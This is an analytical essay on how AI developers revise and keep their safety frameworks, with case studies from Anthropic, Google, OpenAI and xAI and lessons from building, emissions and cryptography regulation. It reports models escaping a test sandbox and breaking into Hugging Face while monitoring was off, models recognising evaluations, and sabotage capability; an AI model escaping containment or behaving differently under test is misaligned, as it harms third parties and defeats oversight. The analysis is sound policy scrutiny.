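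Companies also changed policy files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless corrections. Meta's framework, however, had applied to models that match or exceed the most capable ones until March 2025, when Meta deleted the words "match or", so that it applied only to models that exceed them.

### The threshold that lost its "2x"

A small edit substantially changed Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company described a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it described a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu coded the change as a partially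 announced weakening.

The missing "2x" is the most noticeable change, but it was only an example, so removing it might not count as material under Zhu's own rule for illustrations. Dropping the years 2020 to 2024 matters more, because the company can now choose which period to compare with. The loss of "can or" may matter most, though Zhu does not discuss it. A model that could greatly accelerate research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, met the old description but not the new one, which, read literally, is met only after the acceleration has happened and so cannot serve as a warning.

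Zhu found that revisions repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds and triggers in this way. xAI had promised to deploy only models with a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this limit with a general criterion for whether a risk is acceptable. The old limit was not demanding, but outsiders could have run the benchmark to check whether xAI was in breach.

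### Whether commitments are getting weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu checked whether this depended on the coding rules or on a single company. The share is 70 per cent without the changes that went in both directions, and between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company Zhu leaves out. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions.

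The 306 changes exclude 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in its 2026 revision, so they don't establish that frameworks became weaker overall. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48 per cent of all material changes. These totals don't measure how important each added or lost commitment is, but they do show that readers should not expect a particular commitment to survive a revision at its old strength.

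Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an account, although some had very few strengthenings, such as OpenAI's with two and Anthropic's version 3.0 with four.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33 per cent against 30. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening. When they weakened a commitment, they more often mentioned the general subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker, as DeepMind did with the word "sharpened".

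Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog know the broad changes they intended but lose track of individual sentences. This would explain why changelogs omit many changes, but not why they mention weakenings less often. The second is that organisations display their rules to outsiders and play down whatever reflects badly on them, which fits the pattern. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and notes that staff may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they helped design.

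Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on a third-party review with a similar conclusion. According to the station's summary, the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The summary doesn't identify the reviewer or the protocols, so it adds little to Zhu's evidence.

### How reliable the figures are

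Zhu relied heavily on AI for the study. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did the repeat codings that tested its reliability. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and knew what the study was meant to find. No other person coded the commitments independently. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, so a check by people or by another developer's model would be useful.

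The models mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether the company had announced a change fully or partially.

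The lenient figure is less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The strict figure is therefore the better one to remember, though it includes changes the company only partly announced.

The rates also depend on how changes are counted, because a company that describes its changes section by section will look more secretive if Zhu splits one commitment into three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Nobody has done a similar count for safety rules in other industries, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

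### A duty to list every change

California law and the EU's code of practice already require companies to explain revisions to their frameworks. Zhu argues that an explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, did not mention 67 per cent of the changes. An account's length had little relation to how much it revealed. Accounts with more separate items tended to reveal more, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

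Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and state the direction of the change, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu would accept a redline as meeting this duty.

Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 shows why a redline helps. The company called its two main updates minor, said neither significantly changed the policy's substance, and mentioned smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced all 61 commitments and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. One concerned the comparison that decides whether a Risk Report has to cover an internal model. Anthropic marked this change in the redline but did not mention it in either of its written summaries.

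A redline is not enough on its own, because it marks a corrected comma in the same way as a removed safeguard and leaves the reader to work out which edits matter. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. With a list of material changes, the developer decides what is material and could leave out whatever it would rather not discuss. It would be better to require both, so that readers can use the redline to find omissions from the list. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, so the burden can't be very great, though it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

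Readers also need access to the old texts. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents. One entry, from June 2026, covers a revision of the automated-research threshold that the company made partly to "clarify how the threshold is operationalized". Without the earlier text, nobody outside the company can check whether the revision did more than clarify.

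With all this in place, a developer could still weaken a promise, but critics, employees and regulators would learn of the change when it happened, rather than sixteen months later, as they might have with the promise to pause.

### What the data can say about wording

Zhu's figures do not show whether properties last longer than methods. The "method" category, one of nine in the study, covers how a company conducts its evaluations. A promise to run a particular classifier would fall under mitigation, and so might a promise that novices will get no help from the model. On the strict reading, 72 per cent of the changes in the "method" category were silent, compared with 60 per cent for triggers and thresholds, but Zhu did not test whether the differences between categories could be due to chance.

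Zhu's coding is not neutral between the two positions either. When Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to reduce risk to acceptable levels, it swapped an action for a result, and Zhu coded the change as a weakening. The label seems right in that case. But people who favor promising results welcomed much of version 2.0 as a move from rigid methods to better aims, and they might defend some of the 47 changes in it that Zhu coded as weakenings.

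Researchers could use the data Zhu has released, which include the old and new wording of each commitment, to study whether a commitment's form affects its survival. They would label each commitment as a property, a method or a procedure and compare how many of each kind survived. They would learn little from wholesale rewrites such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which kept hardly anything of any form. They would also have to allow for vagueness. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" can survive many revisions because almost nothing contradicts it, so a simple count would favour the least informative promises.

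The individual cases suggest that a commitment written as a property lasts well while models are far from the limit it describes, but becomes hard to apply as they approach it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research caused few difficulties until its models could do much of a researcher's work. A commitment written as a method can fail at any time, but the failure is often easier to see, as when a compute threshold covers more models every year. A property commitment will be hardest to apply just when the model becomes dangerous. It would help the developer to decide in advance what it will measure at that point, and from which baseline, while it still has little to gain from a convenient answer.

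## Cases where the written commitment did not match the system

Anyone can compare the public versions of a framework, but most of the evidence about whether a company followed it is inside the company. In five cases between 2024 and 2026, enough of that evidence became public to compare the written commitment with what the company did. Writing the commitments as properties would have exposed some of the gaps sooner but hidden others.

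### Anthropic's late and incomplete tests

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed that version and listed four shortfalls. It had swapped the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, finished its latest round of tests three days late, and left basic elicitation techniques out of some of those tests. In one area of risk, it had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

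The three-day delay in testing is the easiest breach to prove but the least important. A delay that short makes little difference to a risk that builds up over months, and Anthropic said its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation.

The missing techniques matter more. They included chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which means taking several answers and keeping the best. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly one time in five. It scores 20 per cent on a test that allows one attempt, but someone who asks ten times and can recognise a right answer will get at least one about 89 per cent of the time. A test without best-of-N can therefore make a model look much less capable than it would be when used by an attacker.

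Anthropic had recorded these limitations in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Outsiders could not check these claims, and they knew about the missing techniques only because the company told them.

The company dealt with three of the four shortfalls mainly by changing the policy. It described a change in practice only for elicitation, where it said it would keep track of such gaps in future. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

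Suppose Anthropic had instead promised only a result, that it would not use or release a model with third-level abilities without third-level safeguards. As far as anyone knows, it kept to that all year, so it would have had nothing to report. It would have avoided an embarrassing admission about three days, but the public would probably not have learned about the weak elicitation. Anthropic's next rule, to match its adversaries' efforts, would have made the omission a clearer breach, but outsiders would still have depended on Anthropic to tell them.

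### Which employees count as attackers

Anthropic's security standard for the third safety level (ASL-3) was already written as a property. It required the company's measures to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic had to consider employees among those attackers, and the only ones the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

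On 14 May 2025, a revised footnote in version 2.2 of the policy widened that exclusion to cover all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whoever they worked for. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its third-level safeguards for the first time.

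The company gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which would not require stealing any weights.

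Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. He suspected that a large share of the company's staff might count as sophisticated under the new definition, which would mean the change was not minor.

The argument about weapons is also weak because a single employee who steals the weights can post them online, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic could reply that a thief would more likely sell the weights in secret, perhaps to a government, and that the standard never covered governments that target the company specifically. But the standard did cover organised crime. On a plain reading of the footnote, it includes a criminal gang that hacks its way in but not one that bribes an engineer with access.

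Anthropic disclosed the amendment, calling it "a minor revision", explaining it in the changelog and publishing a redline. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company's security would have met the old standard on the day that standard took effect. They therefore do not know whether Anthropic gave up part of its promise unnecessarily or changed the promise to fit the system.

Anthropic wrote its promise about "most attackers" as a property, but this did not stop the company from changing the promise's scope by editing the list of who counted as an attacker. A named method would have been harder to get around. Anthropic's non-binding plans of October 2024 included requiring more than one person to approve access to the model weights, making that access temporary, and requiring a written justification each time. If those plans had been binding, the company would still have been publicly committed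 to these controls however it redefined insiders. A property would have worked just as well if Anthropic had fixed its scope in advance, for instance by barring changes to the list of attackers in the months before the standard took effect.

### Google's missing model card

In 2023, Google and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to publish a report, with safety tests, on every significant new model they released to the public. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results.

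Journalists soon noticed that the model was available and the card was not, since anyone could check both. Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a first card about three weeks after the release, about two months before general availability.

The dispute was over what counts as a release. The "experimental" label made no practical difference to a user who could open the model in a browser, and it did not change the risk of misuse, which depends on who can use a model. But the commitment did not say when the report was due.

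Google faced a similar complaint a year later. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked about an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, released on 12 February 2026. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had its own model card.

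Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used that model for seven days when the only evaluations available were of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

In both cases, a promise that Google's models would be safe to release would have hidden the gap. Google said it had done the tests, and no one has shown that either model was dangerous, so the promise might well have been true. The procedural commitment to publish gave critics something specific to cite. It would have worked better with a deadline, such as the first day anyone outside the company can use the model.

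### What GPT-5.3-Codex triggered

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company placed at the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. For models at that threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

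The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that this also broke California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI did not say that the safeguards were in place. In the model's system card (a report on its tests and protections), OpenAI wrote that it had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could find harmful behaviour but not block it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes.

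OpenAI argued in its defence that the requirement did not apply. It said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The framework's table includes the condition that a model have both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, but only in the column describing the risk, which is that such a model could get round OpenAI's controls and leave the company unable to track other dangers. The next column lists the safeguards without that condition. OpenAI reads the condition as applying to the safeguards too. This reading has some support, since the safeguard is presumably there because of the risk described beside it. A second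 table also calls for a misalignment report under long-range autonomy, which would be partly redundant if high cyber ability alone were enough to trigger the safeguard.

Still, the critics' reading is more natural, because a reader looking for what the framework requires will check the column of requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after the release that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI instead published its clarification in the system card.

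The two readings differ more in who has to prove what than in what they require of a model. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that it cannot act autonomously. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by arguing this in a safeguards report and supporting it with tests. But the company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The lack of a good test would have made it hard for the company to proceed on the critics' reading, but it works in the company's favour on OpenAI's reading, because the safeguards are not due until someone finds that the model has this autonomy.

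The evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought some results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted deceptively but was better at sabotage than earlier ones. OpenAI's case for not needing the safeguards rested mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken arguments of that kind.

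No independent party has settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling is known. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, decides whether a model is covered when that is ambiguous. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer was likewise to resolve unintended ambiguities, and the company aimed to clarify the text in the next update.

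This gap would probably have stayed hidden if OpenAI had promised a property such as "no model we use internally can undermine our safeguards." OpenAI would have pointed to its substitute tests and said it had kept the promise, and critics would have had to argue about evidence they couldn't see. But OpenAI published both the rating and the requirement, so the Midas Project could make its case within days.

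Even an exact numerical limit can leave room for argument about which models it covers. Gallagher recounts that xAI published a 50 per cent limit for lying on the MASK benchmark in August 2025, and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI did not dispute the score but said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion. The following week, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks for the test.

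OpenAI could have known earlier that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report, published on 26 August, which describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. One was an alert from a security tool on 27 June. The models had also reached other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

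At the time, OpenAI ran separate monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI said in August that it had focused this monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

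Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on how the framework treats internal testing, which it barely covers. The framework applies to new or updated "deployments" that might plausibly reach a threshold, including agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. For a model still in development, OpenAI commits to choosing a checkpoint to assess if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A model being tested doesn't clearly fall under any of these provisions.

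The requirement at issue in February might have applied to the test. OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 as "High" for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so it was hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. But the requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI does not define, and a test may not count. Even if it did, OpenAI gives monitors and restricted internet access only as examples of possible safeguards and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Nothing in the framework plainly required OpenAI to run its monitor on the test.

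The commitment OpenAI came closest to breaking is in the section on security. For models at the "High" threshold, OpenAI says it will require staff on call around the clock and continuous monitoring of security logs, so that it can respond to incidents rapidly. An alert that nobody acted on for weeks is hard to reconcile with that. One could object that the section is mainly about protecting OpenAI's models from theft, and that an overlooked alert doesn't mean there was no monitoring.

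A more serious clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who all thought the models appeared to have crossed this threshold. Johnston also thought this could be disputed, because one way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was conducting a review.

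OpenAI slowed its work that summer, partly because a different model, Astra, might have reached the threshold. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, but it continued with smaller runs, so this was not a full halt. OpenAI could reply that its evidence was preliminary, and that the framework calls for additional safeguards when a model is only forecast to reach the threshold. The timing of the next revision is harder to excuse. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, but it was only beginning that update in August 2026.

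In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment really was isolated.

### OpenAI's new rules and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI responded to the break-in mainly with new methods. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. An inspector could check most of these rules from logs, but OpenAI announced them in a statement on its website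 and has not yet added them to the framework.

The rewrite is less certain. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that it was under way, while OpenAI said in a statement that it would "evolve" the framework and gave no date. There is no sign of a new version by early December, though one is hard to rule out.

Constantin describes most of the existing framework as dating from December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version. But OpenAI revised it heavily in April 2025, and the disputed clauses are in the revised text. The framework did not clearly cover the test, mainly because of how OpenAI had defined its scope sixteen months earlier and only in small part because of its age.

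It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The company must now keep the two documents consistent. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance document before SB 53 took effect, which Gallagher considers much thinner than its main policy. When a company keeps its detailed promises separate from its legal commitments, it can break the detailed promises without breaking the law.

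Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the break-in triggered no duty to disclose under SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

A property would have helped most in this case. Suppose OpenAI had promised that no model, at any stage from training to retirement, would gain access to computers it had not been authorised to use. The promise would have covered the test without anyone having to decide whether it was a deployment, how large it was or which threshold the model had reached. It would also have been broken as soon as a model first got out, apparently weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff who knew of the promise would have had more reason to investigate the alert in June, though they might still not have done so.

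A property commitment would have defined the failure correctly, but a method commitment could have given an even earlier warning. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every run in which a model uses tools, an inspector could have found the unmonitored test before the model did anything wrong.

### Sorting the causes

Only Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls clearly breached a stated method, and they did no known harm. In the other cases, the company could argue that it had kept its promise. Anthropic had narrowed the scope of its promise beforehand, Google had promised a report without giving a date, and OpenAI had written a trigger that it could interpret in its own favour. In the one case with an actual victim, the text barely covered the system. Better wording about scope and timing would have helped in these four cases, whether the company had promised a property or a method.

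The five cases cannot show how often each kind of promise fails. Most of them became public because someone could compare a specific sentence with a visible fact, such as a missing document or a published rating. If a company broke a promise to keep risk acceptably low and nobody measured the risk, the case would not be on the list. The cases therefore probably understate how often companies break property commitments.

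| Case | Main cause | How it came to light | Developer's answer | Effect of a property commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Missed method | Anthropic's own review | Minimal risk; policy made more flexible | Would have hidden the gap |
| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | Narrowed scope | Changelog and redline | The excluded insiders barely affect the risk | Already a property; would have helped only with a fixed scope |
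| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late disclosure | Journalists saw that the card was missing | The release was experimental | Would have hidden the gap |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Ambiguous trigger | A watchdog compared the system card with the framework | The safeguards apply only with long-range autonomy | Would probably have hidden the gap |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | System outside the text's scope | The victim detected the intrusion | New monitoring; framework to be rewritten | Could have exposed the gap weeks sooner, if it covered testing |

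## What happened when other safety rules moved from methods to results

AI safety frameworks are only three years old. Regulators of buildings, engines and computer security have been deciding whether to require methods or results for much longer, and some of their choices have failed badly.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the best-known economic account of the choice between the two. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The rule takes more work to write because someone has to determine the right number in advance, but the standard takes more work to apply because each driver, and later each court, has to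 work out what "excessive" means. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 4*n*, so the rule is cheaper when *n* is more than 30. Fast change makes the rule more expensive, because the regulator has to pay to write it again whenever it goes out of date.

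| Over three years | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases a year, rule written once | 100 + 60 = 160 | 10 + 240 = 250 |
| 20 cases a year, rule rewritten every year | 300 + 60 = 360 | 10 + 240 = 250 |
| 40 cases a year, rule rewritten every year | 300 + 120 = 420 | 10 + 480 = 490 |

The choice between a detailed rule and a broad standard depends on how many cases the rule would apply to before it had to be replaced. About a dozen companies publish safety frameworks, and each releases a handful of major models a year. A detailed rule on testing for biological weapons might therefore apply to only a few dozen cases before it is obsolete, which favours a standard. A rule that companies must keep logs for 30 days applies every day and hardly goes out of date.

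The calculation leaves out what happens before a standard's meaning is settled. Courts can learn what "excessive speed" means from thousands of ordinary crashes, but the first case to clarify a standard on catastrophic misuse might be a catastrophe.

Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A commitment to a property can be a rule rather than a vague standard, and it can include numbers if somebody can measure them. For example, a limit on exhaust fumes in grams per mile is both a promise about a result and a rule. By contrast, xAI's "appropriate information security standards" concern methods but leave their content to be decided later.

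### Means, ends and management

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes between regulating means, ends and management. A regulator can require a factory to install a particular filter (means), keep its emissions below a limit (ends), or analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it (management). These correspond closely to method, property and procedural commitments.

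In 2003, Coglianese and David Lazer argued that regulating methods works best when companies are much alike, and regulating results works best when the regulator can measure them. Regulating how companies manage themselves is the remaining option when companies differ and results are hard to measure. Much of frontier AI fits that description, which may explain why so many safety frameworks rely on risk reports and reviews.

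Management rules also have weaknesses. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) examined rules for buildings and fire safety, food, and nuclear power plants that had shifted from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He found gaps in accountability at several levels and warned that they could allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese asks governments to analyse the consequences of both result-based rules and their alternatives, because the promise of either in theory is a poor guide to how it will work in practice.

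### Walls that leaked for years before anyone knew

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based system. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the change was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency, and the new code came into force on 1 January 1993. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and let builders decide how.

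Many builders fixed cladding directly over timber frames, with no gap for water to drain. Water that got in through cracks and badly sealed windows rotted the frames. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability, and adds that earlier reviews had blamed the performance-based law. The total depends heavily on the number of affected homes, and a higher estimate of $33 billion assumes 110,000 homes at an average cost of $300,000 each to repair or replace.

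The code stated a sensible property, but nobody measured it in time. An inspector looking at a new wall cannot see whether it will still be dry in ten years. If builders put up 5,000 houses a year with a defect that takes five years to show, 25,000 houses will have it before anyone has evidence of a problem. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. It also finds that insurance and tort law failed to identify and price the main causes, so builders got little warning from premiums or lawsuits either.

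New Zealand's experience is a weaker argument for listing methods than it first appears, because part of the failure was in a list of methods. Alongside its performance-based code, the government published "acceptable solutions", methods that automatically counted as complying. Builders could use other methods if they persuaded the authorities that these would work. The code therefore set a fixed property, and the methods listed under it could be replaced. In the late 1990s, one acceptable solution began to allow frames of untreated pine, which rots much faster than treated pine when wet. Later reforms kept the performance-based code but brought back treated timber and required drained cavities behind the riskier kinds of cladding.

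Someone could have tested whether a construction method kept water out by building a sample wall, spraying it and opening it up. AI developers have no equally convincing test of whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. They do have some advantages over builders. A dozen companies can share a warning more easily than thousands of builders can, and a developer can repair a model on its own servers, whereas leaky homes had to be repaired one by one. But many of those homes eventually showed damage, so investigators could compare them and find the causes. If the harm from AI is rare and very severe, safety researchers may not have a series of failures to learn from.

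### Engines that were clean in the laboratory

Exhaust fumes are much easier to measure than damp inside a wall. American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and regulators had instruments that measured them precisely. Volkswagen still sold non-compliant cars in the United States for years, using software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

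Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare the Volkswagen scandal with one from the 1990s. The EPA sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. According to the Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), a laboratory tested each truck engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions.

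Coglianese and Nash put the judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion. Most of that was for buying back cars and compensating their owners, so it is not directly comparable with the truck makers' $83 million, which was a civil penalty and did not include the much larger sum they agreed to spend on cleaner engines.

In both cases, the law was meant to limit emissions in ordinary driving, but the regulator checked them on a known test, so a company could pass without limiting emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by using portable instruments to measure Volkswagens' emissions as they drove. Since 2017, the European Union has tested new types of car on public roads as well as in laboratories.

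A rule that only required certain equipment would not have prevented Volkswagen's cheating, because the company had installed emission controls and used software to turn them down. The EPA based its case on a different kind of method rule, a ban on "defeat devices" that reduce the controls in normal use. The ban supplemented the emissions limit by addressing the most obvious way to cheat on the test.

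Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their deceptive software on purpose, but a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone wanting it to. Large fines would do less to prevent that, although they might encourage developers to look for it. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, whereas anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions.

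### When a security patch loses its approval

US federal agencies must protect their data with approved cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that performs encryption. An accredited laboratory tests a module against the federal standard FIPS 140, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then validates the version tested. Compliance is easy to check because an inspector only has to compare the version in use with the one on the certificate.

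If someone discovers a flaw in a validated module and the supplier fixes it, the repaired version is not the one NIST validated. An agency may then have to choose between approved software with a known weakness and a safer version that lacks approval. A promise to run classifier C has the same problem, except that here federal rules also require the agency to patch its software.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, stated a general preference for patched cryptographic modules over validated ones with known flaws (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers may use updates to a validated module without waiting for NIST to validate each one, but they must disclose which modules and versions they use and submit new major versions for validation within six months of release.

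FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) replaced this policy. It accepts update streams of modules whose validation is still active, but a note added in October excludes any new algorithm that arrives with an update, because nobody has ever validated it. FedRAMP now approves a starting point and certain permitted steps rather than a single version, much as a programmer proving an invariant checks the starting state and each step. FedRAMP proposed further changes to the list of permitted steps on 14 October.

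Automated testing makes this arrangement safer. A standard cipher has one correct output for a given key and message, so a computer can compare a new version's output with the known answer. Once a supplier has set up NIST's algorithm tests, it can run them on every release. The tests show that the module calculates correctly, though they cannot rule out every other flaw.

The full validation process is much slower. All modules validated under the older edition of the standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. In July, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules under review for the newer edition and 234 in laboratory testing (519 in all, though it gives the total as 521). A provider whose replacement module was still awaiting validation could switch to another that NIST had already validated. Otherwise it could keep the old module or adopt the new one before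 it was validated, but either way it had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP told providers that it could not and would not help them decide.

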